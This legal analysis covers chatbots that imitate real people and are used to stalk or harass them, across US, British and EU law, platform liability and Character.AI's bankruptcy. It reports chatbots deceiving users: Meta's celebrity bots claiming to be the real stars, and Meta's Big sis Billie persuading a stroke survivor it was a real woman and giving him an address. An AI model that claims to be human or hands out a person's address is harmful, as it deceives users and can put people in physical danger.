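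If the prosecution's case rests on a threat, it must also prove that the defendant had some awareness that the messages could seem threatening. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, making new accounts whenever she blocked him. Colorado convicted him without having to show that he knew the messages were threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court set aside the ruling that had upheld his conviction. It held that the state had to prove at least recklessness, meaning that he had consciously disregarded a substantial risk that people would take his messages as threats of violence.

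If a man sends his ex a chat in which the bot he made of her describes how he will kill her, recklessness would be easy to show, because he has read the chat and chosen to send it. If the bot writes the same thing to a stranger and he never sees it, a prosecutor would need evidence that he knew the bot tended to say such things.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that punishing stalking by repeated, unwanted, direct contact raises fewer free-speech problems than punishing a single statement. That argument would apply less to the maker of a persona bot, because the bot contacts strangers rather than the target.

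The First Amendment strongly protects parody of public figures. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled for *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine that had published a mock interview in which a famous minister described having drunken sex with his mother. A crude bot of a senator would have similar protection. The Fifth Circuit distinguished such cases from "crusades of private harassment or intimidation", but it accepted that the First Amendment protects insults. A nasty joke about a private person is therefore not necessarily a crime.

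### Does a labelled bot impersonate anyone?

Many US states also punish online impersonation, often without requiring a second act. Their laws differ on whether anyone has to believe the impostor.

| Law | What the maker has to do | Purpose | Must it be believable? | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Penal Code 528.5 | Impersonate a real person online without consent | To harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud | Yes | One year in jail |
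| Texas Penal Code 33.07 | Use someone's name or persona, without consent, to create a web page or post messages on a site | To harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud | Not for this offence | Ten years in prison |
| New York Penal Law 190.25 | Impersonate someone by internet or other electronic means | To gain a benefit, or to injure or defraud | No separate test | Just under a year in jail |

The California Legislature's *SB 1411* (2010) created the California offence. An impersonation counts only if it is credible, meaning that another person reasonably believed, or would reasonably believe, that the impostor was the real person. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Penal Code § 528.5* shows that the wording has not changed since.

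Under the California test, a bot that everybody recognises as software is not a credible impersonation, however cruel it is. A visitor to a character platform may think the bot talks just like the target, but the test is whether he thinks its maker is the target. He may, since influencers sometimes make bots of themselves, but he is more likely not to think about the maker at all.

A label on the page would not always protect the maker. Some characters claim to be human, and in tests Meta's celebrity bots claimed to be the real stars. If such a claim were convincing, a visitor who had missed or forgotten the label might reasonably believe he was messaging the target herself. One such visitor could be enough, because the definition includes a person who actually believed the impersonation. The maker could reply that the model, not he, made the claim, and the outcome might depend on whether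 he had instructed the bot to deny being software.

A maker has a much weaker defense if he takes the bot's words off the platform. If he posts them from an account in the target's name, or links to the bot from a fake dating profile, readers no longer have the context of a site full of chatbots. That would be ordinary online impersonation, even though a language model wrote the text.

The maker of such a bot would face more legal risk in Texas. The main offence there covers anyone who uses another person's "name or persona" to create a web page, with intent to harm and without consent. It does not require anyone to believe that the target made the page, so labelling the bot as AI would not in itself be a defence. A public chatbot character's page seems to fit the wording well. A bot made as an affectionate joke would not be covered, because its maker does not intend harm. Texas appeals courts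 have upheld the law against free-speech challenges, though not in a case about a chatbot.

New York's law does not define "impersonates" for this purpose. In *People v. Golb* (2014), the state's highest court considered the case of a man who had sent emails in a professor's name that appeared to confess to plagiarism. The court accepted that damage to a reputation can count as injury under the law. But the emails were meant to make recipients think the professor had written them, so the case does not settle whether an openly artificial version of him would count as impersonation.

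California's older offence of false personation carries a longer possible sentence, but most persona bots don't meet one of its requirements. Besides impersonating the target, the maker must do something in her name that could expose her to a lawsuit, make her owe money, or benefit somebody, according to Public.Law's *Penal Code section 529*.

For a bot that gives out an address, California's section 653.2 may be more useful than either impersonation law. It covers people who publish someone's identifying details online without consent, intending to make that person fear for their safety and to cause unwanted contact or harassment by others. It can apply even if nobody mistakes the bot for the target. However, the prosecution must show that the maker wanted the harassment to happen "imminently", which would be difficult if he had left the bot online for months in case somebody used it.

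### Britain

England and Wales have no separate crime of cyberstalking. Prosecutors mainly use the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which has covered stalking by name since 2012. The Act's examples of stalking include publishing material "purporting to originate from a person". A chatbot that speaks as the target fits this description, though Parliament presumably had fake profiles in mind.

The main difference from US law is the mental element. A British maker can be guilty if he *ought* to have known that his conduct amounted to harassment, judged by what a reasonable person with the same information would think. A student who builds a sexual bot of a classmate because he thinks it is funny might escape the American law for lack of intent, but thinking it funny would be a weak defence in England.

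The British law is less helpful to the target in two other ways. It requires conduct on at least two occasions, which raises the same difficulty about a single bot. The prosecution must also normally show that the target felt alarm or distress, so a bot she never hears about is unlikely to qualify. The more serious stalking offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, requires that she feared violence at least twice or suffered serious distress that disrupted her daily life.

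Tahir, Bracewell and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Definition*, argue that this framework leaves police unsure where harassment ends and stalking begins. They contrast it with Scottish law, which has treated stalking as a separate offence since 2010.

Since January 2024, the Online Safety Act 2023 has made it an offence in England and Wales to send a threat of death or serious harm, or to send a message one knows to be false in order to cause harm. Publishing online counts as sending, and a single message is enough.

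A maker who writes a bot's greeting in the target's name, saying that she sells sex, could commit the false-message offence. He must intend the message to harm someone likely to see it, and have no reasonable excuse for sending it. The target could be that person if he expects her to find the bot. If he hopes that only strangers will see it, the offence probably doesn't apply, even though she may be in more danger.

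### The European Union

Some European countries already have laws that would cover Florence's conduct. Tahir and colleagues mention Germany's stalking law, which doesn't require the stalker to come near the victim. It has long covered misusing someone's personal data to get other people to contact them, and since 2021 also spreading degrading content while pretending the victim wrote it. The conduct must be repeated and likely to affect the victim's life significantly. A bot that invites strangers to call a woman could fall under the rule on contact whether or not the strangers believe she wrote the invitation.

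Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires every EU country except Denmark to have certain online offences in its law by 14 June 2027. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, so an act becomes a crime only under a country's own law. The offences protect men as well as women.

The directive defines cyberstalking more narrowly than American law does, as repeatedly or continuously watching someone's movements and activities by digital means in a way likely to cause serious harm. Running a persona bot does not in itself involve such surveillance, though its maker may have spied on the target to keep it up to date.

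Cyber harassment is a better match. One form of it is making someone's personal data public without consent to incite others to harm that person physically or cause them serious psychological harm. That describes a bot with a target's address and an instruction to send men there, and a single act is enough. Another form is joining others in public threats or insults that are likely to cause serious psychological harm. This might apply to a group of pupils who build a bot of a classmate together, but not to one maker working alone.

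### Newer crimes of digital imitation

Lawmakers have responded to AI imitation mostly by banning images and recordings. US federal law now makes it a crime to share, or threaten to share, intimate pictures of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, according to the Justice Department's *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge After Posting AI-Generated Nude Images* (2026). A 2025 British law makes it a crime to create such a picture of an adult or to ask someone else to create one.

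In 2025, Washington State made it a crime to knowingly distribute a "forged digital likeness" in order to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate. The likeness doesn't have to be sexual, but it must be a picture, video or voice recording that is likely to make a reasonable person think it is genuine. A persona bot with a cloned voice might qualify, but one that only writes text would not.

So a faked nude on a bot's page is probably an easily provable crime, while the bot's conversation is left to the stalking laws. Legislators could extend the new offences to text, but they would then be regulating novels, satire and fan fiction about real people. They could avoid most of that problem with a narrower law against setting up an automated system to give out a private person's contact details in order to bring about harassment.

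### Finding the maker

A prosecutor first needs to know who built the bot. In earlier cases, investigators usually started with internet connection records. FBI agents identified Uhlenbrock from the IP addresses linked to his Reddit accounts. Police connected one of Sayer's fake profiles to a house across the street from his. A business's security camera had also filmed a truck like his outside at about the time somebody was using another of the fake profiles.

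Investigations like these can be expensive for victims. The man Yung harassed hired private investigators, who worked with the FBI, and the court ordered Yung to repay him $70,000. Most targets of a persona bot could not pay that much up front.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Florence made tracing harder by using foreign email services that kept no identifying records or did not answer American legal requests. A press report in the AI Incident Database names JanitorAI as a second platform where he built a bot of the professor. JanitorAI did not reply to the reporters, but it may still answer the police, and investigators did obtain subscriber records in this case.

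Speed matters because companies delete data. American investigators can require a US company to preserve its records for 90 days, and can renew the request, while they seek a court order to see them.

Under an agreement in force since 2022, British police can send orders for records directly to American companies such as Character.AI, instead of relying on slow requests between governments. They can do this only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, which includes aggravated stalking but not the basic offence. A victim's evidence that she feared violence or had changed her daily life may therefore affect whether the police can find out who is responsible.

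Since August 2026, authorities in most EU countries have been able to order a service provider in another member state to hand over data, normally within ten days. They can ask for an account holder's identity when investigating any crime, but they can generally ask for the contents of chats only when the crime is more serious. A service that does business in the EU must also have a representative there, though a one-person site may not have appointed one.

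### Reporting it to the police

Even if the law covers such a bot, the first officer who hears about it may not recognise it as stalking. In a survey of two British police forces cited by Tahir and colleagues, 96% of officers felt confident telling stalking from harassment, but only 61% felt confident when it happened online. Officers often treat online incidents separately, so a fake profile, a strange phone call and a visitor at the door become three minor reports instead of one course of conduct.

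The most detailed account of victims' experiences is *What I would have liked from the police*, a study of 53 people in England and Wales who had reported cyberstalking or online harassment. Many had waited, sometimes for years, until they feared for their safety, because they expected the police not to take them seriously. One woman reported the man harassing her only after he threatened to burn down her house with her children inside.

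Some participants got the reaction they had feared. Officers advised them to stop looking, switch off Facebook or change their phone number. Several collected the evidence themselves and felt that nobody used it. One woman had printed every text and email, but an officer at the station dismissed her, saying nothing had really happened. Another participant stopped reporting because nobody had followed up the first complaint.

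Others had much better experiences, and they valued fairly simple things. Officers believed them, gave them a name to contact, told the offender to stop, or rang to say they had not found him yet.

These interviews don't show how common bad responses are. Only 53 of the 1,621 people invited took part, perhaps those with the strongest feelings about the police. The cases date from 2014 to 2016, and the study left out open cases and people whom the police had marked as vulnerable. An officer might still tell the target of a persona bot to stop looking at it, which wouldn't stop strangers from talking to it.

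A target can make the pattern easier for an officer to see by bringing one dated list of everything that has happened, with the bot listed alongside the calls, messages and visits. She should include visits from strangers and what each said about how he got her address. If she has a court order against a former partner, she should bring that too. State police finally arrested Sayer for violating a protection order, which is easier to prove than cyberstalking.

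## Can the target sue the maker or the platform?

A target can sue the maker if she can identify him, and the claims that fit best are older ones that aren't specific to AI. Suing an American platform is much harder. A 1996 federal law shields websites from most liability for what their users post, and it is unsettled how far the law covers text written by a company's own language model. Anyone with a claim against Character.AI also has to deal with its bankruptcy.

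### Court orders against the maker

Most targets want the bot taken down and the maker kept away more than they want money. A protective order is usually the quickest way to get that, and breaking one is a crime. In California, a judge can order someone to stop a course of conduct that seriously alarms or harasses a person and serves no legitimate purpose. The order can last up to five years, and a judge can issue a temporary one before hearing from the maker. In England and Wales, the police can apply for a stalking protection order, which lasts at least two years. A victim of harassment there can also sue for damages and an injunction.

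American courts are more willing to forbid speech *to* a person than speech *about* her. In *Chan v. Ellis* (2015), a Georgia judge had ordered a website owner to delete nearly 2,000 posts about a poet he and his readers disliked. The state's Supreme Court reversed the order because Georgia's stalking law required "contact" with the victim, and publishing commentary to the public was not contact. The maker of a persona bot could use the same argument, since his bot talks to strangers and not to the target. The argument would be weaker if he had sent her a link to the bot, or if the bot gave out her address.

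A court order against the chatbot's maker does not bind the platform, but a moderator who sees the order no longer has to guess whether the target or the maker is telling the truth.

If the target doesn't know who built the bot, she can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena to the platform. Many state courts first require her to show that her claim has some substance and to try to notify the maker, so that nobody can unmask a critic just by filing a lawsuit. She pays for this herself, whereas a police investigation costs her nothing.

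### Suing over the distress

An American court can award damages for intentional infliction of emotional distress if someone intentionally or recklessly caused severe distress through extreme and outrageous conduct. Judges apply this standard strictly. A bot that calls a manager lazy would not come close to meeting it, but one that sends men to a woman's house expecting sex probably would.

A claim for emotional distress can succeed even if nobody believes the bot. In the *Hustler* case, jurors rejected a minister's libel claim because they decided that no reasonable reader would take the magazine's mock interview with him as fact, but they still awarded him $200,000 for distress. The Supreme Court overturned the award because he was a public figure, and public figures can recover for such a publication only if it contains a false statement of fact made knowingly or recklessly. A schoolteacher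 or an ex-girlfriend is normally not a public figure.

The First Amendment can also protect cruel speech about a private person if it concerns a public issue. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled for a church that had picketed near a soldier's funeral with signs about America's sins. A sexual bot of a former partner doesn't raise a public issue, though a bot of a teacher whom parents accuse of misconduct might.

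### Does it matter that visitors know it is a bot?

Defamation is a false statement of fact, made to somebody other than the target, that damages her reputation. A bot that only its maker uses can't defame her, because nobody else reads it. If the bot is public, a defamation claim depends on whether a reasonable visitor would take its words as facts about the real woman.

In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and on the fact that the journalist had not believed the answer. Character.AI has a stronger warning, which tells visitors to treat everything a character says as fiction, so a maker or a platform could make the same argument.

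Labelling a bot as fiction does not always protect its maker from a defamation claim. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a California appeals court upheld a libel verdict against a novelist who had written about a foul-mouthed therapist running nude group sessions. She had changed his name and appearance, but people who knew the psychologist Paul Bindrim recognised him. A persona bot usually keeps the target's real name, which makes the target easier to identify. If a bot of a nurse mentions stealing drugs from her ward, a colleague would know that the nurse had not typed this, but might still conclude that the bot's maker knew something about her, especially if everything else the bot mentions is accurate.

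Defamation law covers only false statements, so the home address, the most dangerous detail in Florence's bots, would not support a defamation claim. Many states let people sue over the public disclosure of private facts, but courts often treat an address as public because it appears in property or voting records.

False light is a related claim that covers false and highly offensive portrayals of a person, even if they don't harm the person's reputation. The portrayal usually has to reach the public at large, so a bot with a dozen visitors may not qualify. Courts in Texas and Florida have rejected the claim altogether.

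A maker might also argue that the model generated the worst lines on its own. The claim against him is strongest if he wrote the false statement in the bot's greeting or definition, or kept the bot online after learning about its output. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, although they can still argue that they weren't careless or that the bot didn't cause the harm.

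### Using someone's name and face

The right of publicity lets people control commercial use of their identity. California's statute covers use of a name, voice, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising, and New York's covers use for advertising or trade. The claim therefore suits a film star whose face is used to sell something better than a private person whose ex builds a free bot to humiliate them.

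The platform may be liable. Character.AI sells subscriptions and advertising, so it earns money from chats with a bot of a pop star. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a California appeals court refused to protect a video game's realistic avatars of a rock band as transformative art, because they showed the musicians doing what they were famous for. A bot that just flirts with fans in a singer's voice would have a similar weakness. A bot that puts the singer in an invented story, such as a trial before a jury of dinosaurs, would have a better defence. If the bot imitated an unknown woman, the platform would argue that her name brought in no extra revenue.

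An older privacy claim, appropriation of name or likeness, fits private targets better where state law has not limited it to commercial use. It covers anyone who uses another person's identity for their own benefit, financial or not. In *Felsher v. University of Evansville* (2001), a dismissed professor had made websites and sent emails in the names of university officials. Indiana's Supreme Court upheld an injunction protecting the officials, accepting that he had benefited by pursuing a personal vendetta. A chatbot that impersonates someone out of spite is a similar case, and the claim can rest on a name alone.

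### Who can act for the dead?

In the United States and England, nobody can defame a dead person, and privacy claims generally end at death. Relatives who want to sue over a bot of someone who has died need either their own claim, such as one for distress, or an inherited right of publicity. About half of American states recognise an inheritable right of publicity in some form.

Jennifer Crecente lived and died in Texas, where the right of publicity lasts for 50 years after death and passes to the parents if there is no spouse, child or grandchild and no will that leaves it elsewhere. It applies only to people whose name or likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it later. Her father could point out that his charity uses her name to raise money, but most murdered teenagers' names have no comparable value. He would also have to show that the bot was a use the statute covers,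 and an experimental character with 69 chats is weak evidence of commercial use.

California's version lasts 70 years after death and can cover someone whose identity became valuable because of their death. That could include a victim whose case became famous, so the law may protect that victim's family better than the family of a victim whose death the press ignored.

Relatives' claims for their own distress don't depend on whether the dead person was famous, but they would have to show that the maker was at least reckless about hurting them. Nothing known about the maker of the Crecente bot suggests such recklessness. The bots that mocked Sewell Setzer are a stronger case, though the accounts that made them were listed as belonging to minors.

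### Digital replica laws

Legislators worried about cloned singers and faked actors have created a separate right against digital replicas. It should help targets because it often applies even when the use isn't commercial. But the new laws deal with pictures and sound.

| Measure | Status | What it protects | Would a text-only bot count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Voice and likeness, including simulated voices | No |
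| California's law on replicas of the dead | In force since January 2025 | Realistic replicas in recordings and audiovisual works | No |
| Illinois's publicity law, as amended | In force since January 2025 | Replicas fixed in recordings and audiovisual works | No |
| NO FAKES Act, US Congress | Bill, reintroduced April 2025 | Highly realistic copies of a voice or visual likeness | No |
| Denmark's copyright amendment | Government draft, July 2025 | Realistic imitations of appearance, voice and similar features | No |

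Tennessee's law goes furthest in covering companies that distribute the tools. A company can be liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. An app sold for imitating an ex's appearance and voice might qualify, but the operator of a general character platform would argue that its software has a different primary purpose.

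The NO FAKES bill would let a person, or a dead person's heirs, demand that a service take down an unauthorised replica. It would also treat this right as intellectual property, so the legal shield for websites would not apply. The Danish draft would give everyone similar protection until 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody and satire. Such rules could force a bot's maker or host to remove the target's photograph or cloned voice, but the bot could still chat under her name.

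Legislators had good reason to leave text out, since a wider law would also cover novels and satire.

The best-known order against a chatbot of a real person came from the Delhi High Court. In May 2024 the Bollywood actor Jackie Shroff asked the court to stop businesses exploiting his name, image, nicknames and catchphrase, "Bhidu". Justice Sanjeev Narula issued an interim order against several of them, including the operator of an unlicensed AI chatbot that imitated Shroff. The court used a broader idea of personality that includes nicknames and a catchphrase. These are words, so its reasoning could apply to a text bot that no digital replica law covers. Narula refused to order the immediate removal of a YouTuber's humorous video about Shroff because he was concerned about creative expression and the livelihoods of people who make such videos.

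The order is a limited precedent because it was temporary, the court made it before hearing the other side in full, and it rested on the commercial value of a star's persona. An Indian teacher whose pupils made a chatbot of her would need a different argument, probably one based on privacy.

### Section 230 and why Herrick lost

Section 230 is the American law that protects websites from being treated as the publisher of "information provided by another". The early case that established how broadly it applies resembles stalking by proxy. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted advertisements on the online service AOL for T-shirts joking about the dead, and told buyers to phone Kenneth Zeran, who knew nothing about them. Soon he was getting an abusive call roughly every two minutes. He sued AOL for being slow to remove the advertisements. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit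 ruled that Section 230 protected AOL even though Zeran had told the company about the advertisements.

Matthew Herrick, whose ex used Grindr to send strangers to his door, tried to avoid that result by suing over the app's design. His lawyers argued that Grindr was a defective product because it had no effective way to detect or block impersonators. The Second Circuit rejected this argument because the ex's profiles and messages had still caused the harm, and the safeguards Herrick wanted would have required Grindr to police what users posted, which is a publisher's work. The judges also rejected his claim that Grindr should have warned him, because he had closed his account a year before the impersonation began and a warning would have made no difference.

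Some courts have since narrowed Section 230 immunity. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents whose sons died in a crash sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a driver's speed, because the claim concerned the company's own feature. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit treated TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old as the company's own speech. Herrick might do better in some courts today, although another user caused the worst of the harm he suffered.

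Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property, but courts disagree about whether it covers state right-of-publicity claims. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits the exception to federal rights. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, let the newsreader Karen Hepp sue Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. A celebrity suing a platform over a persona bot would therefore have a better chance of overcoming Section 230 immunity in the Third Circuit than in the Ninth.

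### When the company's model writes the words

Section 230 protects a company from liability for someone else's information, but anyone responsible for creating information even "in part" counts as a source of it. On Grindr, the ex wrote every message. Meta, however, created the character Big sis Billie itself. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes how the chatbot assured a 76-year-old man recovering from a stroke that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way there and died. Meta could not easily argue that someone else wrote those messages.

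A persona bot's output comes partly from its maker, who supplies the definition, and partly from the platform, whose model writes the sentences. The argument against immunity under Section 230 is that the company does far more than display what a user typed. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect AI that generates new content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it does not cover generative AI.

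On the other side, the lawyer Jess Miers argued in 2023 that these systems produce nothing until a user prompts them and are more like autocomplete or search summaries, which courts have protected. Her argument has some force for persona bots, because a maker who writes "she lives at 14 Elm Road and loves surprise visitors" has composed the invitation and the model only rephrases it.

A court could find the company immune for the address, which came from the maker, but responsible for a false story about drug use in the same conversation, which came from the company's model. The target would then get the least help with the address, the detail most likely to bring somebody to her house.

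Section 230 protects users as well as companies, so the maker could also try to invoke it by arguing that the platform's model wrote whatever he had not typed. If the maker's and the platform's defenses both succeeded, nobody would be liable for what the bot made up. That is unlikely, since both helped create the replies, but each will probably blame the other.

### What the court decided in Garcia

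Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, was the first to test many of these questions. She sued as the mother of a user, over what a fictional character told her son before his death, not over the bots that strangers later made of him.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the case go forward but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let claims continue against Google, which had close ties to the company.

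Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chats. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. The company asked for permission to appeal immediately and, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025), told the court that the ruling could affect millions of Americans' access to information through AI.

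The ruling did not address Section 230, because the defendants had not based their motion on it. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 against Walters either. Companies may doubt that the defence would work, or may not want to lose the first big case about it.

Browning reports that Garcia settled with both companies in January 2026, after others had filed similar suits in New York, Texas and Colorado. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court dismissed the case in October. A settlement creates no precedent, and Conway's order is one trial judge's view, which other courts are free to reject.

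Her reasoning would help even a target who had never used the app, because product liability generally protects bystanders as well as customers. The target could argue that a character-creation page with no check for street addresses is a defective design. But product claims focus on physical injury, so a target injured by someone who came to her home would have a much better case than one who lost sleep and changed jobs.

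In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers. California requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. If a visitor came to a target's door because a bot had convinced him it was human, she could argue that the missing disclosure had injured her.

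Section 230 doesn't apply in Europe. EU law protects companies that host users' content only until they know it is illegal. It also lets a target claim compensation for distress caused by misuse of her personal data. She has to prove the distress, but it doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. For a private person targeted with a text-only bot, this is probably a better claim than any she could bring against an American platform.

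### What the platforms can say for themselves

The Fourth Circuit's reasoning in Zeran's case is still the platforms' best argument. If every complaint created a risk of liability, a company would have to investigate each one quickly or delete whatever people complained about. Deleting is cheaper, because a free character earns a platform almost nothing and a lawsuit over it could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A cautious company would therefore delete the character after nearly every complaint.

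Some complainants would abuse the system. A councillor could get rid of a bot that mocks his voting record, and a violent man could report the bot his former wife uses to rehearse confronting him. Fan fiction writers would lose characters who happen to share a name with someone litigious. The makers of these bots would get no hearing, and few would pay a lawyer to get a free chatbot back.

Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that current First Amendment doctrine protects AI-generated content despite the harm it does, and that courts will probably strike down laws dictating how platforms moderate. The Supreme Court now treats platforms' decisions about what to carry as editorial judgment, like a newspaper's. Even requiring platforms to receive and answer complaints, as New York did for hateful posts, might count as compelled speech. Mei does not welcome this result and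 wants courts to rebuild the doctrine to deal with automated speech.

The prediction goes further than Conway did, and it would not defeat every lawsuit over a persona bot. The First Amendment has never fully protected defamation, true threats or speech that is part of a crime, and a private lawsuit over one bot threatens editorial freedom less than a statute governing a whole site. Mei's argument is most persuasive against broad duties, such as a requirement to remove all "harmful" characters.

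A narrower duty would answer most of the platforms' objections. A company could be liable only if it left a private person's address or phone number in a chatbot after she complained. Moderators can spot such details easily, and satirists rarely need them. The duty would not help a target if the chatbot is cruel but doesn't reveal where she lives or how to reach her.

### Claims against a bankrupt company

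Character.AI's bankruptcy filing automatically paused private lawsuits against the company, but suits against other people, including the bot's maker, can usually continue. States can also generally keep enforcing their consumer laws against the company. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc.* names the company and its two founders as defendants. A target would struggle to sue the founders herself, because she would have to show that they were personally at fault for the bot that imitates her.

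Someone already harmed by a Character.AI bot would file a claim in the company's bankruptcy and wait for a share of whatever was left, which might be small. The company blamed its failure partly on potential legal liabilities and was losing $8–9 million a month by August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

She probably couldn't turn to the new owner for that money. The company has asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. Buyers pay more if they don't inherit the seller's lawsuits, and the higher price goes to everyone the seller owes. When American Airlines bought the assets of its failed rival TWA, flight attendants with discrimination claims against TWA lost the right to pursue American. Judge Fuentes wrote for the Third Circuit,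 whose rulings bind the Delaware court, that the claims were "connected to or arise from the assets sold". A claim about a persona bot seems to fit that description, since the bot is among the assets for sale.

The buyer of a business is still liable for its own conduct. General Motors sold its business to a new company in 2009, and Texas later sued the new company over the collection of drivers' data since 2011. In a 2025 ruling in *In re Motors Liquidation Company*, the New York bankruptcy judge Martin Glenn confirmed that claims based solely on the new company's conduct can go ahead. But he made Texas remove its allegations about the old company, even though the state wanted them only to help a jury set the size of the penalty.

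If a bot keeps giving out a woman's address after the sale closes, she may have a claim against the new owner for what happens from then on. She might not be able to rely on a complaint that the old company ignored in 2025. The ruling doesn't bind the Delaware court, but it is a good reason to send the new owner a dated complaint.

Cases are harder when the maker published the bot before the sale but the harm came after it, for example if a stranger uses a bot published in 2025 to find the target in 2027. *Important Court Decision Addresses Scope of Successor Liability Releases* (McCullough and Duncan, 2012) describes a New York ruling that a buyer may be liable for the seller's earlier conduct if it injured nobody until after the sale. Delaware's law is less favourable to the target. Under the Third Circuit's *Grossman's* decision (2010), a claim can arise when somebody is exposed to the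 harmful product, even if the injury appears years later. A court might decide that the target was exposed on the day the bot went online, before the sale.

The target could argue that nobody told her about the bankruptcy sale before the 18 November deadline for objecting. Courts are reluctant to take away a claim from someone who had no chance to object. In 2016 the Second Circuit allowed owners of GM cars with faulty ignition switches to sue the new company, because the old one had known about the fault, or should have, and had not warned them of the sale. In a 2026 case about a solar energy firm, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware barred companies that had received proper notice from suing the buyer, although they could still defend themselves against its claims. A target who doesn't know that a bot of her exists is very unlikely to have had notice of its sale. One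 who complained about her bot last year may be in a weaker position, especially if the company wrote to her about the bankruptcy.

Bankruptcy law's privacy rules mostly don't protect targets. Jones's list of court filings shows that an official appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman on 18 November to advise the judge. But the rules the ombudsman applies protect personal information that people gave a company to get a product or service for themselves, and it was the chatbot's maker who gave Character.AI the target's name and address.

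Her details may also have ended up in the models behind the bot. Jones notes that Character.AI trains its models on people's interactions, and that a model can retain personal information from its training even after the chats are deleted. In earlier cases, the FTC made companies destroy models built on improperly collected data. The state attorneys general cited those orders when they asked the judge to exclude sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. A single target has almost no chance of winning such an order, and would have trouble proving that the model retained her information.

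If the judge approves the sale, the wording of his order will matter more to people with claims than the general rules, because a buyer can agree to take on particular liabilities. GM's buyer, for example, accepted responsibility for injuries caused by cars the old company had made. Character.AI did not mention any such promise to people harmed by its characters in its 2 December announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*.
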